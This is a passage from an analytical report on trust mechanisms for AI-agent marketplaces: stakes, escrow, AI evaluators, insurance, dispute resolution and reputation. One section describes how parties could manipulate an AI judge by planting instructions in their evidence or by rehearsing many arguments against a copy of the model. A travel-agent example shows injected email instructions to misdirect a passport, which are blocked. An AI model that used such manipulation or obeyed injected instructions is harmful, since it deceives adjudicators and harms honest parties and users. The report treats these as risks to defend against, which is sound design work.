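(1 − *q*)*P* − *qS* − *c*,

and a seller that submits junk, at no cost, earns

(1 − *p*)*P* − *pS*.

Honest work pays at least as well as cheating when

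(*p* − *q*)(*P* + *S*) ≥ *c*.

What matters is therefore how much more often the evaluator rejects bad work than good. An evaluator that rejects 90% of everything catches most junk but gives sellers no reason to be honest. For the $100 order, where honest work costs $60, an evaluator that catches half of all bad work leads to these stakes:

| Chance of rejecting good work | Smallest sufficient stake | Honest seller's average profit at that stake |
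|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $40 |
| 0.1 | $50 | $25 |
| 0.2 | $100 | $0 |

If the evaluator rejects more than a fifth of good work, no stake is suitable, because any stake large enough to deter cheating would make honest sellers lose money on average, and they would leave.

At these minimum stakes, however, cheating is exactly as profitable as honest work for a seller that can do the job. A seller that can produce only junk would still make $40 an order in the first row and $25 in the second. Keeping such sellers out requires a stake of at least (1 − *p*)*P*/*p*, which is $100 here. At that stake, an honest seller would still make $20 an order on average if the evaluator rejects a tenth of good work.

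Deterring careless work can require a larger stake than deterring junk. A careless seller that spends $30 instead of $60 saves less than one that delivers junk, but its work is harder to tell from good work. If the evaluator rejects careless work 20% of the time and good work 10% of the time, the stake has to be $200, and the honest seller's profit falls to $10.

Improving the evaluator is usually better than raising the stake. If the evaluator caught 90% of junk and still rejected 10% of good work, a capable seller would need no stake to stay honest, and a stake of about $11 would keep out sellers of junk. Stakes also tie up money, so a seller with 200 open orders and a $50 stake on each has $10,000 it cannot use. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), which studies stakes alongside reputation, also notes that higher stakes can raise the cost of honest work.

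Checking only some jobs saves money but requires much larger stakes. If an operator audits one order in ten and always reaches the right verdict, the formula gives a stake of $500 for the $100 order. At the same audit rate, a simulation in *AME* (2026) with different assumptions about penalties led to a recommended stake of seven times the reward, which few small sellers could afford.

### When buyers can lie

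The formula assumes that *q* reflects honest mistakes, but a buyer that has received good data can save $100 by calling it bad. If a dishonest buyer is also the evaluator, it rejects everything. Good and bad work then have the same chance of rejection, so *p* − *q* is zero and no stake can make honest work more profitable than cheating.

A buyer can still send an independent evaluator a false complaint or misleading evidence. To discourage this, the operator can require a deposit from a buyer that contests a delivery and keep it if the complaint fails. If the payment is $100 and false complaints succeed 10% of the time, the deposit must be at least 0.1 × $100 / 0.9, or about $11, to make lying unprofitable. With that deposit, a buyer that received junk would still gain about $44 on average by complaining, even if the evaluator recognised junk only half the time.

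It is safer to destroy the seller's forfeited stake, or pay it into a fund that compensates victims in other trades, than to give it to anyone involved in the trade. If a $50 stake goes to the buyer, a successful lie brings the buyer $150 and the deposit has to rise to about $17. If it goes to the evaluator or the operator, they profit from rejecting good work. A buyer can also cheat by writing requirements that nobody could meet, so both sides should sign the acceptance test before the money enters escrow.

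### Tests, re-execution and proof

| Method | Jobs it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | File conversion, code with a test suite, data in a fixed format | Sellers can make work that passes the tests and is otherwise useless |
| Re-execution | Calculations that always give the same result | It can cost as much as the original job |
| Formal proof | Bookings, payments and document access under precise rules | The rules may misdescribe what the parties want or what is true |
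| AI evaluator | Reports, designs and other work that requires judgement | It can approve plausible but poor work, or be manipulated |

Automatic tests are the best choice where they fit, because they are cheap and neither party can influence them. Sun and colleagues tried them on ERC-8183 jobs in which the seller had to compute a fingerprint of a document, using cases with wrong answers, unresponsive evaluators and other faults. An evaluator that simply signed a verdict paid for all 12 bad submissions and only 8 of 16 good ones. Replacing its judgement with an automatic check stopped all the bad payments, but still only 8 good submissions were paid, because the evaluator had to run the check. Once sellers could run it themselves, all 16 were paid. Operators should let sellers run the check wherever a program can decide the outcome.

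Strict tests can reject good work for trivial reasons. In a related trial, eight AI models made 64 attempts at such tasks and computed the right answer every time, but nine final answers were in the wrong format. Extracting the answer from the surrounding text recovered all nine. An operator should let sellers check the format before they submit, because each such rejection adds to *q*.

For the hotel dataset, a program can count the rows and look for missing dates, but a seller could invent prices that pass these checks. Comparing a random sample of rows with the hotels' records makes this kind of fraud harder. A sample of 20 rows has an 88% chance of including at least one false row if 10% of the rows are false, but only a 33% chance if 2% are. The seller must commit to a fingerprint of the file before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, the seller could correct only the sampled rows.

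In re-execution, somebody repeats the job and compares the results. This works for calculations but not for most text written by AI models, which varies from one run to the next. If repeating a job costs $60, checking one order in ten adds $6 to the average order. Some systems instead accept the result unless a challenger proves it wrong within a set time, which works only if somebody has a reason to check. A special chip or a cryptographic proof can show that a particular program ran, without anyone running it again. Sun and colleagues point out that this shows the work is good only if the program's conditions match what the parties agreed.

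Formal proof can control an agent's actions during the job as well as the final payment. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) have the agent work inside a restricted program called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the researchers expect AI provers to make finding proofs practical.

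In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the booking fails because the agent cannot prove that the hotel qualifies. If it tries to follow emailed instructions to send the passport elsewhere, that fails for the same reason. Once the bookings are confirmed and the visa is granted, the agent proves this and collects €300 from escrow without needing the family's approval.

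The proof guarantees only what the contract can express. It could prove that the hotel dataset covers every date, but not that a hotel really charged $140 on one of them. The hotel rating comes from an "expert", an AI model and prompt that both sides fixed at signing, and the contract treats its verdict as true even if it is wrong. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets the €300 back even if the agency did everything right. The parties must also trust the Airlock's software and its description of what each tool does. The method suits recurring tasks whose templates people can review once and use many times.

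### AI evaluators

Much of what agents sell takes judgement to verify, and the evidence that models can do this is less encouraging. Sun and colleagues had 14 models judge 120 chatbot answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. By those ratings, 48 answers were good enough and 72 were not. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, approved 19 of the poor answers and failed to approve 19 of the good ones. The larger Qwen3.6 Plus was stricter, approving 16 of the poor answers but failing to approve 25 of the good ones.

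With the error rates of Qwen3.5 9B, the $100 order would require a stake of about $76, and honest sellers would lose about $30 per order. Even with no stake, an honest seller would make only about 40 cents. These figures are rough, because helpfulness is vaguer than a contract's requirements and a fifth of the answers were just below the cutoff. A specific checklist should give better results, but an operator should measure both error rates on its own kind of work before relying on any model.

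An evaluator also has to give its verdict in time. GLM-5.3 gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it used up its computing allowance. In an ERC-8183 job, each of those failures would end in a refund to the buyer.

Adding evaluators helps less than it seems to, because models make similar mistakes. When Sun and colleagues required approval from both Qwen3.5 9B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, 17 of the 19 wrongly approved answers still got through. The other two were blocked because Gemma gave no usable verdict, so Gemma caught none of the mistakes by disagreeing. The arithmetic is the same as for buying agents' correlated price estimates. With a correlation of 0.3, seven evaluators are equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than about 3.3.

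Evaluators can also take bribes, or secretly belong to the buyer or seller. A newly created evaluator with no stake has little to lose, so even a small bribe could be worth taking. Sun and colleagues derive how large an evaluator's stake should be. If corrupt approval of a job is worth *G*, the job needs *k* approvals, and a corrupt evaluator loses its stake with probability *d*, each stake must be more than *G*/(*kd*). For a gain of $100, three approvals and a 50% chance of punishment, each evaluator must stake about $67. The result holds only if somebody can prove that a verdict was corrupt, which is difficult when the quality of the work is a matter of taste. Punishing wrongful approvals but not wrongful rejections would make evaluators too strict.

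One proposal in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* requires evaluators to post stakes and assigns them at random, so that a buyer cannot choose a friendly evaluator. The draw gives more weight to larger stakes, so no one gains influence by splitting a stake among false identities. A rich party could still stake enough to be chosen often. If principals are identified, a market can also bar them from judging their own trades.

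### Insuring money entrusted to an agent

Escrow works when the buyer is only paying for a service, but some agents must handle the buyer's money to do the job. An agent hired to convert $1,000 into another currency needs the $1,000 before anyone can check the result, so holding back its $2 fee does little to protect the buyer.

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard, which treats the fee and the entrusted money separately. The fee stays in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. The buyer can insure the entrusted money with an underwriter, a firm that takes on a risk in exchange for a premium. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to post collateral. If a covered failure occurs, the provider forfeits the collateral and the underwriter pays the rest of the loss, up to an agreed limit. If the buyer declines to pay the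 premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if a person explicitly accepts the full risk.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent loses the $1,000, and its provider posts $300. The underwriter expects to lose 5% of the remaining $700, which is $35. With a 10% margin for costs and reserves, the premium is $38.50, many times the $2 fee. At that failure rate, the agent is not worth hiring for a simple currency exchange, and the customer can tell this from the premium before hiring it.

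Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew the risks exactly and charged only its expected loss, buyers insured 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. When it charged twice that, they insured 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. These reductions exclude the premiums buyers paid, so they overstate the benefit. The demand for collateral also stopped some risky jobs, and the failure rate fell by 12% to 23%.

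The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt when it charged no margin and made a profit at every margin from 10% upwards. The small deficit was probably bad luck, since a premium equal to the expected loss breaks even on average. An underwriter that recognised none of the risky jobs lost far more, $67,483, even though its cover was so cheap that buyers took it on 82% of jobs. Heavy demand for insurance can therefore be a sign that an insurer is heading for bankruptcy.

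The simulation omits two serious risks, correlated failures and collusion. Failures in the simulation are independent, but agents that share a model can fail together. An underwriter that covers 1,000 jobs of $100 each, with a 5% failure rate, expects $5,000 in losses, but one faulty model update could cost it up to $100,000. It should cap its exposure to any single model. Buyers and sellers in the simulation also never collude. If one party secretly controlled both sides of the $1,000 job, it could fake the loss, collect $1,000, forfeit its $300 of collateral and keep $661.50 after the premium. An underwriter needs to know who both principals are before it sells cover.

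### Correcting a payment after release

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues for fully automatic settlement. An agent cannot be sued, so a smart contract should serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. Neither side then has to trust the other or wait for a person. Final payments also protect honest sellers, because a buyer can't use a seller's data for a month and then reverse the charge.

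A smart contract can only carry out the verdict it receives. Sun and colleagues passed their AI evaluators' decisions through an ERC-8183 escrow 3,840 times, and it followed every one correctly, including the approvals of poor answers. Automatic settlement therefore suits jobs where a program can check the result, but it is risky where the verdict depends on judgement or the price could be a mistake, as in *Quoine v B2C2*. The seller can still send the money back after an irreversible transfer, but somebody has to be able to force it to.

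An operator can keep settlement automatic and add a delay that depends on the amount. A 32-cent request can settle immediately, while a $100 payment might wait 24 hours after approval. A seller waiting for the $100 may owe $40 of it to the agent that labelled the data, and long holds throughout a market would leave many sellers short of cash. The escrow could release $40 when the automatic tests pass and the other $60 a day later, with the seller's stake locked until then. If the seller disappeared after the first payment, a $50 stake would cover the buyer's loss, provided the rules allow that use.

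An override meant for correcting errors can also be used to steal. The sample ERC-8183 contract lets an administrator replace its code, so whoever obtains that administrator's key could take the money held for every open job. A safer override would be able only to pause a job or send its money to the job's named buyer or seller, and would require signatures from two people from different organisations.

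## Resolving disputes at a cost the trade can bear

An evaluator may wrongly refund the buyer or pay the seller, and the escrow standard ERC-8183 gives the loser no way to challenge the verdict. Correcting such errors requires a record of what the agents agreed and delivered, a rule for who should win on given facts, someone to decide the facts, a remedy, and a way to make the loser comply.

Suppose a buyer complains that its $100 hotel dataset has no weekend prices. The signed order specifies every date in March, and the file's fingerprint proves which file the seller delivered. The market's rules require a full refund if more than 2% of the dates are missing. A program counts the dates and triggers the return of the $100 from escrow, so the dispute costs almost nothing to resolve. It would have cost more if the order had specified only "good coverage", because somebody would have had to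 interpret that, or if the seller had already been paid, because somebody would have had to recover the money.

### Private judges in medieval trade

Medieval merchants often had no court that could reach a cheat who had left town. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how private judges could have kept merchants honest anyway. In the model, no two traders meet twice, and none can see how a partner has treated others. Each trade goes as follows.

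1. Each trader can pay a fee, *Q*, to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and either of them may cheat.
3. A victim who paid for the query can complain to the judge, at a cost of *C*.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay the victim an amount *J*.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force payment, but the judge permanently records a refusal.

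Other traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a cheat who doesn't pay loses all future trade. Traders check the record because only those who do can complain later.

Let an honest trade earn each side 1, and let cheating an honest partner earn *α*, which is more than 1. Let *f*(*J*) be what it costs the cheat to pay the judgment, including the cost of moving the money, and let *δ* be how much a trader values the next trade relative to the present one. Honest trade can then sustain itself if

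max(*α* − 1, *f*(*C*)) ≤ *f*(*J*) ≤ (1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

The judgment must make the cheat pay at least as much as it gained by cheating, and the victim must receive at least as much as it costs to complain. But the judgment must not exceed the value of the cheat's future trade, or the cheat will give up that trade instead of paying.

In the $100 order, the seller earns $40 by working honestly and an extra $60 by delivering junk. Suppose a query costs $4, a complaint costs the buyer $50 and transferring money is free. A $100 judgment is large enough to deter cheating and make complaining worthwhile. The seller will pay it only if it expects at least three more orders, each worth $36 after the cost of the query, assuming it values future profits as much as present ones.

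The conditions can hold even when disputes are expensive. Milgrom and colleagues calculate an example in which cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a complaint costs three times an honest profit, and half the value of any payment is lost in transfer. Honest trade still survives if traders value the next trade at 90% of the present one. Since nobody then cheats, traders pay only for the query.

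The historical evidence is weaker than the model. Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries, but Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) states that those fairs had no private judges and relied on public institutions, including a dedicated court. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), who survey economic history more widely, also reject the view that private institutions successfully replaced public authority. Milgrom and colleagues note that merchants at the fairs did not have to query a judge before each contract. The fairs could jail cheats and controlled who entered, so they are a better guide to a marketplace with an operator than to a permissionless one.

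### Whether agents meet the conditions

Software agents can easily check a partner's record before every trade. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, points out that the law merchant system requires far less information than a blockchain's full transaction history, because a trader only has to know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment. The system also lets a cheat clear its record by paying the judgment.

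In the model, traders keep their identities. The biggest obstacle is that a principal can drop an agent's name when it has an unpaid judgment against it and trade under a new one. An operator should therefore record the judgment against the pseudonym that links all of the principal's agents, and refuse all of them entry until someone pays it.

A single market's records may not be enough either. Milgrom and colleagues observe that a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and still return to Champagne in good standing. An agent can likewise cheat in one marketplace and keep trading in another unless the operators share lists of unpaid judgments. Even a shared list does not deter a seller that plans to leave the trade, so the market still needs escrow and stakes.

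The basic model also assumes the judge is honest and never wrong. Milgrom and colleagues relax the first assumption by letting the judge threaten to report a false judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. Traders can protect themselves if they all expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand again. They then refuse and skip that trade, so the judge gets no bribe and loses a fee. It is harder to stop a trader with a real unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it. A public log that nobody can alter would help, because the judge could not delete an entry. But a corrupt judge could still refuse to rule against the cheat in the first place.

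### Who should decide

A card chargeback lets a buyer's bank reverse a payment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the merchant bears the loss unless it can show that the payment was authorised and authenticated. That is hard to show when an agent made the purchase, and merchants without an accepted form of proof are likely to use their existing fraud controls to block agents. Chargebacks are cheap for buyers and need no lawyer, but they aren't available for irreversible stablecoin payments.

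A platform can decide faster, because it already holds the messages and payment records and may control the escrow. But it has a reason to favour whichever side brings it more business. In arbitration, the two sides agree to accept a private judge's ruling, which courts in most countries will enforce. An arbitrator who spends a few hours on a case can easily cost more than a $100 dataset.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how Polymarket, where people bet on real-world events, settles disputes. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it stands. If somebody does, holders of a token called UMA vote on the answer, and larger holdings carry more weight. This keeps costs down because most proposals go unchallenged. By October 2025, about one question in 250 had been disputed, although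 those questions accounted for $972 million of trading.

AI adjudicators are the cheapest way to decide cases that need judgement. Vaughn (2026), in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, mentions an "Internet Court" in which 1,001 AI validators resolve a case for less than $1.50. Using so many validators adds little reliability if they tend to make the same mistakes.

The costs and times in this comparison are rough, because they vary by provider.

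| Method | Cost of a $100 dispute | Speed | Likely errors | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card chargeback | Low for the buyer, higher for the seller | Often weeks | Refunds to dishonest buyers | Banks want to keep their cardholders |
| Platform decision | Low | Minutes to days | Rulings based on incomplete logs | The platform may favour its best customers |
| Arbitration | Often more than $100 | Weeks or months | Gaps in the evidence | One side may bring the arbitrator repeat business |
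| Token vote | A bond and the voters' time | Days | Disagreement over vague wording | Large holders may have bet on the outcome |
| AI adjudicator | A few dollars or less | Minutes | The same misreading in many cases | Someone chooses the model and its instructions |

This market needs more than one method of resolving disputes because its orders range from 32 cents to thousands of dollars. Every dispute should go through a cheap method first, and a slower, more independent one should be available to correct wrong decisions.

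### Recording the terms of a deal

Whoever decides a dispute has to know which terms applied. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of private dispute resolution, and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, a free standard for recording those terms. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that a buyer's agent retrieves the terms before it commits and checks them against a fingerprint quoted for that transaction. The parties record the fingerprint with the payment, and each keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can show that its copy's fingerprint matches the recorded one, so neither has to trust the other's records. The fingerprint alone can't reproduce the terms, so at least one side has to keep its copy.

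Sellers can adopt the standard in stages. At the simplest level, a seller publishes its terms at a fixed web address and treats payment as acceptance. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, drafted before the launch, no binding legal authority yet establishes whether such a payment commits the agent's principal. Adding the fingerprint proves what the terms were, and a signature from the buyer's key proves that somebody accepted them. The fullest version also names a dispute service and the law that applies. Even then, a court may have to decide whether the agent had authority to sign, and consumer law may override the terms.

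The AAA acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". It can even prove that a buyer agreed to a useless remedy, if the seller's terms send every dispute to a forum that charges $500. The standard has an optional link to the dispute service's catalogue, which agents can read. If the catalogue lists fees, a buying agent could use it to reject terms that make a complaint cost more than, say, half the purchase price.

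For trades that are numerous and small, Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* recommends that a trusted program check, before or around the time of payment, whether the seller delivered what it promised, because resolving disputes after a failure would cost too much. *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026), a white paper that accompanies the protocol, likewise argues that safeguards should be proportional to the stakes, since a two-dollar web request does not need the infrastructure of a five-million-euro contract.

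The American Arbitration Association has also published a broader paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. According to the summary in the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, markets are unlikely to build the missing legal infrastructure by themselves, and courts would then apply doctrines not designed for AI agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. In a podcast described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), McCormack and Hoffman discuss class actions over errors repeated across thousands or millions of transactions.

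GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), by contrast, argues that existing law can allocate liability and that the main gap is in practical ways to prove authority and provide evidence. Both organisations have something to gain, since the AAA provides arbitration and GLEIF is the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers. GLEIF is probably right about simple questions of attribution, where UETA already works fairly well. The AAA's concern is better founded for mistakes between machines, where the judges in *Quoine v B2C2* disagreed about whose knowledge mattered. A market needs good records in either case, and it can start keeping them without waiting for a new law.

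### Language models and Polymarket disputes

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace the token voters. They found 558 disputed questions on Polymarket, 259 of which had reached a final outcome. Five models with web search answered each of these 259 three times, and the majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreement with the final outcome | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
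| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

How consistently a model answers is a poor guide to how often it agrees with the voters. The search version of GPT-4o repeated its answer far more often than the ordinary version but matched the voters less often.

These figures may overstate how well the models judged the evidence. Only the prompt restricted the models to information from before the vote, so a model may have found reports of the outcome. The researchers also did not compare the models with a simple rule, such as always answering "No", which might have matched many outcomes too.

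A model can also agree with the voters when they are wrong. One disputed question, with more than $200 million of trading, was whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and bettors disagreed about whether this was a suit. The token holders voted "No". Many traders complained that a few large holders had too much power, while UMA's co-founder rejected claims of manipulation. The study would count a model that answered "No" as successful even if the complaints were justified. On yes-or-no questions, if voters are right 90% of the time and a model agrees with them 90% of the time, the model may be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time. To measure the model's accuracy, an operator would need cases with known answers, such as datasets in which it had planted errors.

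The models could not predict which questions would lead to disputes. The researchers gave four of them the rules of 1,098 questions, half of which had later been disputed, so guessing would have been right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time but missed two-thirds of the disputed questions, and GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events in the world, not from unclear wording. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the models may have missed ambiguities, and the suit dispute was about the meaning of a word. The models are more than a year old, but an operator still should not assume that a model can identify risky orders in advance, and should let any order go to appeal.

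### How parties can manipulate an AI judge

Polymarket questions usually concern public events, so a model can consult many news reports. In a dispute over a private dataset, nearly all the evidence comes from the buyer and the seller, who both want to influence the decision. They could try the tactics that swayed some shopping agents, such as planting instructions in their statements or claiming that a product is popular.

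A party that knows which AI model will judge its case can also test many versions of its argument on a copy of the model and submit one that works. Suppose a seller of junk has a 1% chance of fooling the judge with any one version. If the chances are independent, trying 100 versions gives the seller a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. Parties can't test 100 arguments on a human judge before the hearing, although human judges make mistakes too.

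An operator can make it harder for parties to rehearse their arguments against the judge by choosing the judge at random from several models after both sides have submitted their evidence. It should also limit the length of submissions and require facts to be entered in fixed fields. Each case should be run twice, with the order of the parties' statements swapped, and sent to a person if the decisions differ. These precautions won't help much if the same argument misleads every model, so being able to appeal to a person matters more than the number of models.

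### A process for the $100 order

For an order of this size, a market could use four stages.

1. A program reruns the test that both sides signed. This takes minutes, costs a few cents and settles complaints about missing dates or wrong formats.
2. If the test does not settle the matter, an AI judge decides within an hour for about $1.50, which the party that complains pays.
3. The loser has 24 hours to appeal to a person with no stake in the outcome. The appeal costs $50, and the disputed money stays in escrow.
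4. Arbitration or a court remains available for large losses, and for many small claims with the same cause.

Whether anyone uses the third stage depends on who pays for it. If each side bears its own fee, a buyer that spends $50 to try to win back $100 can expect to gain only if its chance of winning is above one half, so a buyer with a 40% chance would give up. If only $40 is in dispute, even a certain win would not cover the $50 fee. A wrongly rejected seller that stands to lose its $100 payment and a $50 stake has more reason to appeal, and should do so when its chance of winning is above one third.

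Refunding the fee after a successful appeal lowers these thresholds to one third for the buyer and one quarter for the seller. The operator should pay the refund from a small charge on all orders, because a successful appeal means the market's process made a mistake. Requiring the other party to pay a fee to defend itself would allow extortion. A dishonest buyer could threaten to appeal and demand $40 to drop the case, and an honest seller facing a $50 defence fee might pay.

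The whole process can be cheap if few cases reach a person. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 orders go to the AI judge and five of those go to appeal. The AI hearings cost $75 and the appeals $250, or about 33 cents per order. Having people hear all 50 cases would cost $2.50 per order. The operator should also spend about 25 cents per order to have a person review five randomly chosen decisions that nobody appealed. This helps estimate the judge's overall error rate, since losers appeal only the errors they think are worth contesting.

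When one faulty model update spoils 200 orders, the operator can combine the complaints and have a person decide the shared question once, for 25 cents per order. Even the AI judge costs too much for a dispute over a 32-cent web request. The operator could refund buyers automatically in such cases, up to a weekly limit for each buyer, and investigate sellers that draw many of these complaints.

The operator can enforce a decision only to the extent that it controls something the loser values. Escrow and the stake cover the $100 refund. If an award exceeds what they cover, the rest becomes an unpaid judgment against the principal, as in the medieval model. A small seller ordered to pay $1,000 may never do so, because its future trade may be worth only $200. Excluding the loser also requires common rules, because in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, no operator can exclude it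 from every place it might trade.

The market's terms should describe the AI judge's decision as an instruction to the escrow, not as an arbitration award. Calling it an award would invite the loser to challenge it in court, which would cost far more than $100. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that automation has raised new questions about what US federal arbitration law permits. The American Arbitration Association uses AI to analyse documents and draft proposed settlements, but people make the final decisions.

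### Why a complete AP2 record may not settle who pays

Suppose a user asks for March hotel prices "including weekends". The shopping agent drafts an AP2 mandate for "March hotel prices", omitting "including weekends", and the user approves it. A seller advertises "daily prices" but delivers only weekday prices, for $95. Every signature is valid, the seller is on the permitted list and the price is below the $100 limit, but the user cannot use the data.

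The record would probably defeat a claim that the purchase was unauthorised, but it doesn't show whether "daily" included weekends, or whether the user or the agent's provider should bear the cost of the omission. Legal Context Protocol lists terms enforcement and dispute resolution among the matters that AP2 leaves to others. Stone (2026) argues more generally in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents, that a valid cryptographic proof does not mean that anyone has fulfilled the contract.

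Standard message formats don't solve this problem either. IETF's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), another draft, specifies how agents could file disputes, submit evidence and receive decisions. The market still needs rules that assign the loss, such as these:

| What went wrong | What the record proves | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The price exceeded the limit, but the payment went through | The approved limit and the amount paid | The company that failed to check the mandate |
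| The agent left out a requirement, and the user approved the draft | What the user approved | The user as far as the seller is concerned, with a possible claim against the agent's provider |
| The data did not match the seller's description | The description, and the file if the order includes its fingerprint | The seller |
| A thief used the agent's key | Valid signatures, but not who made them | The user until they report the theft, then whoever accepts the revoked key |

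In the weekend case, a judge would first have to decide whether "daily prices" included weekends. If it did, the seller should refund the $95. If not, the seller keeps the money and the user can try to recover it from the agent's provider. The provider's terms may exclude such claims, so an operator that wants users to have this protection must require providers to accept liability, up to a stated amount, before it admits their agents.

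## Recording conduct so that cheating costs future business

If a seller keeps a buyer's $100 and delivers nothing, and future customers can see that it did, the seller loses the profit it would have made from them. Reputation deters cheating only when this lost profit would be more than the seller gains by cheating.

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the 11th-century Mediterranean who relied on agents overseas to sell their goods. Using letters that survived in Cairo, the economic historian Avner Greif argued in 1989 that the merchants told one another about dishonest agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member of the group. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this account in 2012, pointing to evidence that the merchants also used courts. Even if Greif was right, the threat of exclusion worked in a community where a cheat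 could hardly return under a new identity.

Online markets offer cleaner evidence. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, one under his usual name and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. The team also found that one or two negative ratings on a new name made no difference to the price (2003 working paper with the same title). A new name had little reputation to lose, so a seller who cheated soon after starting would have gained nothing by switching to another. The experiments covered one dealer and one kind of good, so the 8.1% may not apply to datasets.

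### When a cheat can start again

Suppose a seller fills one $100 order per period and values each period's income at 90% of the previous one's, a discount factor of 0.9. Honest work earns $40 a period, so the business is worth $40/(1 − 0.9) = $400. Taking the money and delivering nothing earns $100 once. If cheating barred the seller from ever trading again, the seller would give up $400 to get $100.

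If the seller can return at once under a new name, it collects $100 now by cheating and still has a $400 business next period. That business is worth 0.9 × $400 = $360 today, so cheating is worth $460 in total. The same reasoning applies in the next period, so the seller would never deliver anything.

Buyers can reverse this by offering new names worse terms. For instance, a newcomer might have to sell its first datasets for the $60 they cost to make, and receive the money only after a reliable check.

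| Unprofitable periods for a new name | Value of cheating once | Value of staying honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $460 | $400 |
| 1 | $424 | $400 |
| 2 | $391.60 | $400 |
| Seller can never return | $100 | $400 |

Two unprofitable periods are enough here. A waiting period without work would be much weaker, because a cheat could register a hundred names in advance and let them age. Delays in the record also matter, because if a bad rating appears only after the seller has taken a second order, cheating on both orders and then working through the two unprofitable periods is worth about $452.

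The number of unprofitable periods newcomers need also depends on the seller's patience. With a discount factor of 0.8, they need three. Below 0.6, all of the seller's future business is worth less than $100, so no treatment of newcomers will deter it from cheating. The same is true of a seller that plans to leave the market.

The eBay discount would work slowly. If newcomers' only handicap were having to charge $8.10 less, they would have to do so for 17 orders before the loss outweighed the extra $60 from cheating once.

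### The cost to honest newcomers

An honest new seller looks exactly like a cheat that has returned under a new name, so it also has to go through the two unprofitable periods, which reduce the value of its business on arrival from $400 to $324. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that no rule can significantly reduce this cost for honest newcomers in a large market.

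In their model, players meet at random and each gains 1 if both cooperate. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can take new names for free. In each period, newcomers replace a fraction *α* of the players.

The best arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". An established player may cheat a newcomer, who cooperates anyway and earns better treatment from the next period on. Average welfare is then

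1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

of what full cooperation would give. If a tenth of the players change each period, the market loses about 5% of its value. If a quarter change, it loses about 14%. Turnover among AI agents could well be high, because a principal can create one for a single task.

A more generous rule would trust newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous period. This works in theory, but in a large market somebody nearly always makes a mistake or causes trouble on purpose, so newcomers would rarely be trusted.

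Friedman and Resnick also found that dues are least wasteful when they transfer value to established players instead of destroying it. A discount for a newcomer's first buyers is therefore better than compulsory busywork. An entry fee has a similar effect, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude a poor honest seller. A stake of slightly more than $60 would also deter the cheat in the example but, unlike a fee, requires somebody to decide who has cheated.

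They prefer the solution suggested earlier for principals, giving each participant one pseudonym per market that cannot be replaced. A blind signature lets the intermediary issue the pseudonym without learning whose it is, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Newcomers then deserve trust from the start, because a cheat cannot come back under a new pseudonym.

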